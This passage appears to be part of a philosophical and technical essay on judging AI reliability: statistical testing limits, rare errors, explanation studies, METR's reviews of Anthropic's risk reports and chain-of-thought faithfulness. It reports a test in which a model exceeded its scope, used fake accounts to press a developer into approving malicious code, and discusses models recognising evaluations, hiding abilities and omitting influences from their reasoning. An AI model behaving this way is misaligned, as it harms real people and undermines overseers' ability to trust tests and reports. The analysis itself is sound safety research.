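Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about whether computational reliabilism requires transparency. They say that more transparency "is not always necessary", but later say that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out the conflict and think the first statement fits the theory better. They argue that an explanation does not make a system more accurate but may help a user catch errors, which would make the system and the user together more reliable.

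The scientific indicator comes closest to requiring understanding. In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán explains why it is needed, using the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted by a court. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, which is not what AUC measures. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

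Durán nevertheless calls the network unreliable, because nothing connects it to what researchers know about crime. One way to make that connection is to build scientific knowledge into the system, and checking this requires some understanding of its design. The other is to compare the system's outputs with existing knowledge, which requires no such understanding. For example, the system BenevolentAI suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Researchers could check the suggestion against what they knew about the virus and test it in the laboratory, regardless of how the system had arrived at it. Since Durán accepts either way, computational reliabilism does not require anyone to understand the system's reasoning here.

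Using Shen's framework, one can also reject the face classifier without looking inside it. Wu and Zhang tested whether it could separate two sets of photographs, but anyone using it to identify criminals would need it to pick out people who have committed crimes from the general population. That is a different contract, and a conviction is an imperfect record of who has committed a crime. Someone who knows how courts and police work can see the difference without knowing anything about neural networks.

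Schmidt and Blatt make a better case that some understanding is still needed. They consider a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this might misjudge a contaminated laboratory. They argue that the same output can lead an expert to a true belief and a beginner to a false one, so reliability belongs to the system and its user together. They also think the required success rate should rise with the moral stakes.

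Most users cannot discover such limits themselves and have to rely on certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt argue that certifiers need a "construction model", which describes the system's main parts, how they interact, what problems the developers foresee, and what they have done about them. Certifiers can use it to see where errors might come from, and so what to test. This is a limited concession to the view that judging reliability requires understanding the system's reasoning, because a construction model can be complete without explaining how a neural network inside the system reaches any particular output.

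### Rare but egregious errors

If reliability is a matter of how often a system is right, one terrible mistake in a million barely changes it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk, which Durán's 2025 paper discusses, that some errors are so egregious that a single one should end our reliance on a system, even if they are too rare to affect its success rate. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that police use to identify suspects, which places an innocent person at the scene of a crime.

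The first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software that had worked on the earlier Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket's horizontal velocity became too large for the number format the software used to store it. The rocket veered off course and destroyed itself.

Durán accepts that the objection is serious and replies differently to different kinds of error. Some errors, such as a one-off hardware fault, are bad luck and do not show that anything is wrong with the program. To identify them, Durán proposes running the program again under similar conditions, since an error that recurs is probably systematic. But this reply covers few cases. As Shen notes, software generally gives the same output for the same input, so most serious errors would recur. One of Durán's reviewers also pointed out that nobody could have rerun the Ariane launch.

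For systematic errors, Durán distinguishes three situations:

- The system has met conditions outside those it was reliable in, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition cameras. Users should suspend their reliance in those conditions and can keep it elsewhere.
- People were relying on a bad indicator, such as the accuracy of the criminal-face network. They should replace it once a better one is available, and may have to give up their belief in the system's outputs.
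- Nobody had thought of an indicator that was needed. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Here Durán relies on doctors and researchers to examine serious cases and overrule the system.

The first reply is the most convincing, but it depends on testers finding out which condition caused the error. They can often do this from outside, for instance by running the program on the same faces with and without masks. Sometimes they need to know about the data, as with the pets' prescriptions, and sometimes they need to read the code, as the investigators of Ariane 5 did. If they cannot find the cause, they do not know under which conditions it is still safe to rely on the system. So understanding becomes more valuable after a serious error, even to people who were right to rely on testing before it.

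Humphreys's objection is weaker against Shen's framework, because the success test there does not have to be an average. A hospital could take severity into account by writing a contract that counts the dosing program as a failure if it ever recommends a fatal dose. But confirming that very rare errors never occur can take an enormous number of tests.

Durán also suspects Humphreys of asking for more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide. Inspecting a system's reasoning would not provide that certainty either, because an inspector can also overlook a rare fault. The Ariane software was ordinary code that engineers could read, but they launched the rocket without catching the fault.

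### Whether reliability is enough to justify a decision

Smart and colleagues accept that people can be justified in *believing* the output of an opaque but reliable system, but they deny that this is enough to justify acting on it when the decision seriously affects someone's life. Their example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Its scores can influence whether prisoners are released, yet a prisoner cannot tell the program about extenuating circumstances. Even if the scores are accurate for 10,000 prisoners as a group, they do not explain why a particular prisoner would reoffend.

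Smart and colleagues argue that a morally justified decision must be open to challenge and that somebody must be answerable for it. Opaque models meet neither requirement, so the researchers propose surrounding these models with a moral "wrapper" of human procedures that do.

This objection is a good reason not to let a test score settle whether to use a system, but it does not show that people need to understand a system to judge its reliability. Understanding the system may not meet the objection either. If a risk score just added up five published numbers, it would be transparent, but a prisoner still could not get it to consider anything else. The prisoner needs to know which facts about them went into the score, and needs a person who can correct those facts and overrule the result.

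Durán and Jongsma agree that reliability does not by itself justify acting. They describe a program that detects when a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can trust the prediction completely and still disagree about what to do, and knowing how the program reached it would not settle which risk to take.

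## How much reliability testing can establish

A hospital cannot confirm by testing that its dosing program will never recommend a fatal dose, because a program that has passed every test might still fail on the next patient. But a series of tests without a failure does give an upper limit on how often the program fails.

### What a clean run of tests rules out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and testers try it on *n* of those inputs, chosen independently. It passes every test with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run has exactly that chance:

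(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3, so with more than a few dozen tests the limit is close to 3/*n*.

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate within that limit could still mean up to about 1,000 failures a day.

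| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass all the tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit. To get that probability, testers also need to judge, before testing, how reliable the system is likely to be.

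If the system fails once in *n* tests, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. Developers will then want to fix the fault, but the repaired system is a new one, so strictly speaking they have to start counting tests again. This matters for AI models because D'Amour and colleagues found that even copies trained with different random seeds can behave differently.

It takes far fewer tests to show that a system is unreliable than to show that it is reliable. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious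 Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Nine runs out of 43 is consistent with a rate of about 11% to 35%, which is enough to establish that there is a problem. If all 43 runs had been clean, the rate could still have been as high as 6.7%. Either figure would apply only to the test conditions, in which the model had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release.

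### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers want the flight-critical parts of a commercial aircraft to have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. To show this by testing alone, they would need three billion ten-hour flights without a failure, which is about 3.4 million years of flying. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut that to about 340 years.

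In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded from calculations of this kind that statistical testing cannot establish such a figure. They also considered two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but they showed that this still takes far too much testing.

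The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, so that one can cover for another. If two versions each fail on one flight in 100,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on only one flight in ten billion. But if even 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, both will fail on one flight in ten million, a thousand times as often. Checking that coincidences are rare enough takes about as much testing as checking the combined system directly, so Butler and Finelli did not think engineers could assume independence. The same problem arises when a company uses one AI model to monitor another, since both may miss the same things.

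Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that a clean record shows little if people start with no idea how reliable a program is. For example, if testers begin by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and the program then passes 3,000 tests, its chance of passing the next 3,000 is 3,001/6,001, or almost exactly half. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that people can scientifically justify claiming as "relatively modest".

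According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing, most strongly for the systems with the strictest requirements, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What evidence about the design can add

Besides tests, engineers have other evidence of a program's reliability, such as mathematical proofs about it, the care that went into writing it, and experience with similar programs. This evidence matters most for rare faults, because tests provide little evidence of how likely those are.

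Suppose that, before testing, engineers think there is a 10% chance that a program contains a certain fault. If the fault would cause a failure once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 tests without a failure reduce that chance to about 0.5%. If it would cause a failure once in a million uses, the same tests reduce the chance only to 9.97%. The engineers would need evidence beyond these tests to be confident that a fault this rare is absent.

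Evidence about a system's design can sometimes provide assurance about untested cases with little effort. If the mail sorter's developer deletes senders' names from every message before the sorter sees it, the sorter cannot use those names as a cue on any message, however unusual. No number of tests could establish that as firmly. The developer can know this from the design alone, without understanding how the sorter reasons from the remaining words. But the sorter might still learn to recognise a sender from a favourite phrase.

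Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining tests with evidence of this kind would let engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but not high enough for the most demanding uses. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* suggests changing the systems to make the evidence easier to get. It argues that mathematical verification is practical only if engineers design a system with it in mind, and that reliability analysis requires a small number of components that interact in simple ways. A large neural network is nearly the opposite. Its developers choose the overall structure, but training sets billions of weights, and nobody arranged them to be easy to check.

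### When use differs from the tests

The 3/*n* limit applies only if the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the system will receive in use. If some kind of input makes up a share *s* of real use but never appears in the tests, the system could fail on all of it, and the limit becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 3/*n*.

If 3,000 tests find no failures but leave out 1% of uses, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, or 11,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. More tests of the same kind will never bring that limit below 1%. For the sender version of the mail sorter, the tests leave out mail from new senders, on which the system is about as accurate as a coin toss. At this point, working out what the tests have left out is usually more valuable than running more of them.

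The tests also have to be independent. If a tester produces 3,000 questions by rewording 100 original ones, and the system handles all the rewordings of a question the same way, they count as only about 100 tests, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 3%.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to account for. An attacker searches for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it repeatedly. An input so rare that a random sample would almost never include it could then become the most common one the system receives.

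### When a system can recognise a test

The limit also depends on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. That assumption is safer for a mail sorter than for language models, which can often tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models and found that all of them could tell the difference at rates well above chance. Among the commercial models, each developer's newest model did best. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found signs of the distinction in models' internal activations.

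These results show only that models can recognise tests. Li and colleagues asked each model whether a conversation came from a test, but a model may not make that judgement during a task unless asked. It could also recognise a test and behave as it would anywhere else.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise are informative. If it recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 tests without a failure provide about as much evidence as 300, and the upper limit on its failure rate in use rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, a run without failures sets no upper limit. Tests can also overstate the failure rate because, as Li and colleagues note, a model might behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

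This has already made some test results hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the follow-up to the AISI incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement should carry over to real use if it came from better training, but it may not if the models behaved better because they recognised that they were in a test.

More realistic tests should help, and AISI has been comparing its tests with records of its own staff's use of an AI coding tool. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that realism may not be enough. Many of the risks AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI models. A well-informed model given such a task would have good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details.

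### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A tester who only counts failures loses information about how likely each query was to fail. A query with a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer will usually pass a single test and look the same in the results as a query with no chance of producing one. Researchers have tried to use these probabilities to estimate failure rates far below 3/*n*.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often small language models would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when their inputs came from a precisely defined distribution. They picked tokens whose true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would usually never produce the token,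 so it could show only that the rate was below about one in 22,000.

Wu and Hilton compared two kinds of method:

- Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the model produce the token, then corrects for having looked in unusual places. If an input is 1,000 times as common in the search as in the real distribution, it counts for a thousandth as much.
- Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its internal values. It fits a smooth probability distribution to them, then calculates how much of that distribution lies where the model would produce the token, even if none of the recorded inputs came near it.

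Importance sampling and extrapolation from internal values both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and some may be practically impossible to find. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a long secret password, a search is unlikely to find that password. Extrapolation doesn't require an example of the failure, which is why researchers remain interested in it despite its weaker results. Both methods used white-box access, but neither required anyone to understand why the model produced the token.

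In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used a method that is easier to apply to large models. They estimated the probability that each test query would produce a harmful output, instead of just recording whether it did so once. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. By extending the trend, they could forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they studied included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power.

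A factor of 1,000 would let 3,000 tests support a forecast for three million uses. But the forecast assumes that the trend will continue, so it is not a limit like 3/*n*. It uses near misses to predict worse cases, and the model with the secret password may produce no near misses. The test queries must still resemble the real ones, and the model must not behave differently because it detects the test.

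### How METR judged Anthropic's models

Judgements about advanced AI systems have to combine several incomplete kinds of evidence. In August 2026, Anthropic published a long assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

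Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating partly by arguing that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It also argues that serious misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models, how it trained these ones, and the results of its alignment tests. The report argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from a misaligned model. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

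METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section that October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the evidence from alignment training or safeguards was strong enough to support that conclusion, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

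The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Evidence about ability reasonably carried more weight. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, it cannot do so on any input, however rare, so nobody has to estimate how often it would try. Although a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, it could hide one it has, which is why the claim about hidden abilities matters so much. Clean results on alignment tests, by contrast, have all the problems above: the dangerous behaviour might be too rare to appear, might depend on a situation outside the tests, or might disappear when the model recognises a test. METR (2026) had already raised that last problem in March, in a review of Anthropic's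 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

None of METR's reasons for agreeing required understanding how the models reason. But METR's conclusion was about the risk of catastrophe, not whether the models were misaligned, and people who want to look inside models think doing so is most needed for judging misalignment.

Evidence that a model lacks an ability also goes out of date. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) considered a different risk, that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could lead to a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. It did not rely on Anthropic's evidence, which included a staff survey that METR thought showed little. By November, METR still found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's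 July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's best tests of research ability had meanwhile become too easy to show its models' limits.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it for themselves.

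## Whether explanations help people judge reliability

Tests reveal little about inputs that the testers left out, so anyone judging a system also needs some idea of where it might fail. An explanation of the system's reasoning could provide this. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing the judgements of people who saw explanations with those of people who saw none, or with the same people's judgements before they saw the explanations.

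### Wolves and snow

The best-known success comes from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), who presented LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME explains one output of a classifier at a time. It makes altered copies of an input, such as a photograph with parts hidden, and records how the classifier responds to each. It then fits a simple model to those responses and highlights the parts of the input that carry the most weight in that model. LIME doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

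Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. It learned from 20 photographs, in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again.

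| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but nearly half the students had already noticed the clue about snow in the two mistakes. Every student saw the explanations, so the study can't separate their effect from that of a second look. It also had no good classifier for comparison, so trust could have fallen just because the explanations made students more suspicious of everything.

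Another experiment in the same paper avoids that last problem, because people had to choose between two classifiers. Both sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The posts came from a collection in which scikit-learn's developers found that posters' names were among the strongest cues. The classifier trained on the original posts scored 94.0% on the ordinary test but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. The other, trained on posts with many of the misleading words removed, scored 88.6% on the ordinary test and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by the ordinary test would therefore have picked the wrong classifier.

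Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 100 people online for each version of the explanations, all of whom knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw up to six highlighted words for each of six posts, and most chose the better classifier because a poster's name is obviously not evidence about religion. A better test could also have shown which classifier to choose, and Ribeiro and colleagues themselves relied on one that used 1,638 web pages, but most participants chose correctly without seeing those pages.

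### How much an explanation should contain

Most systems use many cues at once, so their developers have to decide how much to simplify explanations. In a 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of explanations separately, using a music recommender they had built. It chose artists by finding people with similar tastes among about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo.

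Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. The soundest explanations showed some of the system's actual decision trees. Less sound ones showed a single tree that approximated the trees' combined vote, and the least sound showed only one question about one feature. More complete explanations showed more of the similar listeners and added the system's confidence, and the most complete also included a diagram of the whole process.

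Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's mental model from 0 to 10 by counting correct statements and subtracting incorrect ones. They had expected explanations with medium soundness and completeness to work best, but most people who received these scored near the bottom. The group with the soundest and most complete explanations had three of the top four scores, including the highest, 8.4. People with sound but incomplete explanations did badly and expressed more uncertainty. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

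People who saw complete but unsound explanations, which were very simplified, had the second-best mental models on average, but they also gave the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations. One of them couldn't understand why the explanations kept mentioning only loudness. The distrust was justified, since the system used more than one feature.

With only four or five people in each group, these results are suggestive at best. The study also measured understanding, rather than whether participants could estimate how often the recommender would choose a song they liked. Still, it revealed a problem with judging a system by its explanations. Despite having a full list of the recommender's inputs, every participant assumed at some point that it used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice.

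### Accepting advice that is wrong

People who use a system for advice also have to judge which of its answers to accept. Several early studies found that explanations made people more accurate at such tasks. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the AI and 74.6% for people with the AI's help. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, whether or not it improved their judgement.

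Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

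But the law questions are weak evidence about the effect of understanding an AI's reasoning. No program could produce reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote an argument for each possible answer. These arguments contained no information about how the AI had reached its answer. The result shows that a good argument for a wrong answer can persuade people, which would also be true if a person had given the answer.

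*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested understanding more fairly, because its explanation was the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. For example, it valued each bathroom at $350,000. Some people saw these numbers and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions nearly always predicted the same price.

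In the first experiment, people who saw the numbers in the two-feature model were the best at predicting its prices. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better by accepting its prices. The model badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

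The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which people priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model. In the fourth, a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual helped people correct the mistake, and the difference between those who saw the numbers and those who didn't essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment.

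Reading the same numbers as the participants, the researchers saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartment to expose this. They were looking for a case where the model would fail, whereas the participants were pricing apartments. So the experiments are good evidence against displaying a model's workings to everyone by default, but they don't show that reading a model is useless for finding its faults.

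### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The argument that understanding is needed depends most on shortcuts that nobody suspects, since people can test for the ones they do suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added either a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, so that a model would learn to use it as a shortcut. They confirmed that the model had done so by adding the same feature to other images and counting how often the model switched its prediction to that class.

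In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others to notice for themselves. People saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none:

- attribution maps, which highlight parts of the image
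- concept scores, which measure how far the output depends on a concept that somebody has named, such as stripes
- the training images that most influenced the output.

These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
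| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective when people did not know what to look for, which slightly understates how well two of them worked. Even without a warning, people who saw attribution maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a lower median rating than the sound one, while people with no explanation rated them equally. But that lower rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose staff felt neutral about a faulty model might well go on to use it.

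The one clear success came from the method that discovers the least, because somebody has to name a concept before the method can score it. Anyone who can name a shortcut can test for it as the researchers did, by adding it to some images. Adebayo and colleagues also found that attribution maps often highlighted a tag or stripes the model was not using, so the maps can cause false alarms.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score how well different methods do so. A good score would mean that an explanation contains the information needed to detect a shortcut, but people could still overlook it.

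### Practice at finding mistakes

If people miss faults because they are not looking for them, practice might help. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. An AI gave advice on each review, and LIME highlighted ten words in it. After ten reviews, three quarters of the participants practised on eight more, where they corrected the highlights, said whether the advice was wrong and got feedback each time. Everyone then judged another ten reviews.

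Participants also estimated how many of the AI's ten answers were right, which makes this one of the few experiments to measure judgments of reliability directly. The true number was eight, and people guessed about six both before and after the practice. Their accuracy with the AI's help fell from 67% to 63%. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they changed their minds 34% of the time before the practice and 28% after it, although the AI was usually right.

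The design may explain much of this. The AI was wrong on four of the eight practice reviews but only two in every ten of the others, so the practice made it look worse than it was. The feedback on the highlights was also a misleading guide to the AI, because the researchers had edited LIME's highlights to fit written guidelines on spotting fake reviews and treated the edited version as correct. Participants were therefore learning which words should matter, and these may not have been the words that drove the AI's advice.

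### How faithful language models' reasons are

A language model can write its own explanation, and many models now work through a problem in a long reasoning trace before they answer. Researchers often measure the faithfulness of a trace by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a statement that a professor favours option C. They keep the cases in which the model switches to C when given the hint. A second language model then decides whether the trace mentions the hint, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes.

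Results vary widely, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and others, the rate at which reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint was often below 20% and sometimes as low as 1%. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers twelve models with downloadable weights, whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites another 2026 experiment, in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

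Other researchers alter a step in the trace and check whether the answer becomes less likely. By one such measure, the steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of a trace had no influence on the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a reasonable point about what the hint test measures, because a trace could truthfully give some of the considerations that produced the answer and omit another, making it incomplete but not false. But for someone deciding whether to accept the answer, the omission can matter just as much as a false statement, because they would want to know that the model had changed its answer because of the professor.

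Users often see even less than the trace. The companies behind the leading commercial models usually show only a summary of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a gap between what models with downloadable weights write while thinking and what they include in their answers. All these measurements are from March 2026 or earlier. Training has a large effect on faithfulness, so newer models could score quite differently.

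### People reading a model's reasoning

Even a faithful trace can contain bad reasoning, and then it helps only if readers notice the mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in AI-written reasoning about moral situations, each with a picture. They showed 800 people one example each and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
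|---|---|
| No planted mistake | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers were worst at noticing missing steps, which were also the most common fault in the models' ordinary reasoning. A confident tone lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone.

People who agreed with the AI's verdict also trusted it more and reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that agreement makes readers less critical. The influence could partly run the other way, since finding an error gives a reader a reason to reject the verdict. The researchers chose moral questions as a worst case because they have no agreed answers to check against.

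Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used questions with definite answers from an Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their participants had finished high school and could follow the subjects, but most could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned money for judging correctly. The participants were in five groups of 25. The table's figures for wrong answers follow from its other two columns, because half the answers were wrong.

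| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against helped. Their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and barely more wrong ones, and they judged as accurately overall as people who saw both sides. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer.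 Each group made about 200 judgements, so even the difference between 54% and 60% could easily be chance.

The one advantage of the arguments for and against was that people accepted fewer wrong answers. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments after seeing R1's answer, so they did not describe R1's reasoning. If the advantage is real, it came from giving readers something to weigh against the answer rather than from any insight into R1.

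### What readers can check

Faithfulness matters most when people are judging a whole system, because a false explanation could make a bad system look sound. In an earlier study by Sharma and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with faithful ones. But people overlooked the apartment model's mistake even though its numbers were perfectly faithful.

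For a single answer, it matters more whether the reader knows enough to check it. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, book reviews were the exception, and explanations on that task made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI mostly made mistakes on reviews that people found easy, so they may have learned to rely on it less. Palod and colleagues similarly found that traces and summaries helped most when people were familiar with a problem, and arguments for and against helped most when people did not think they could solve it.

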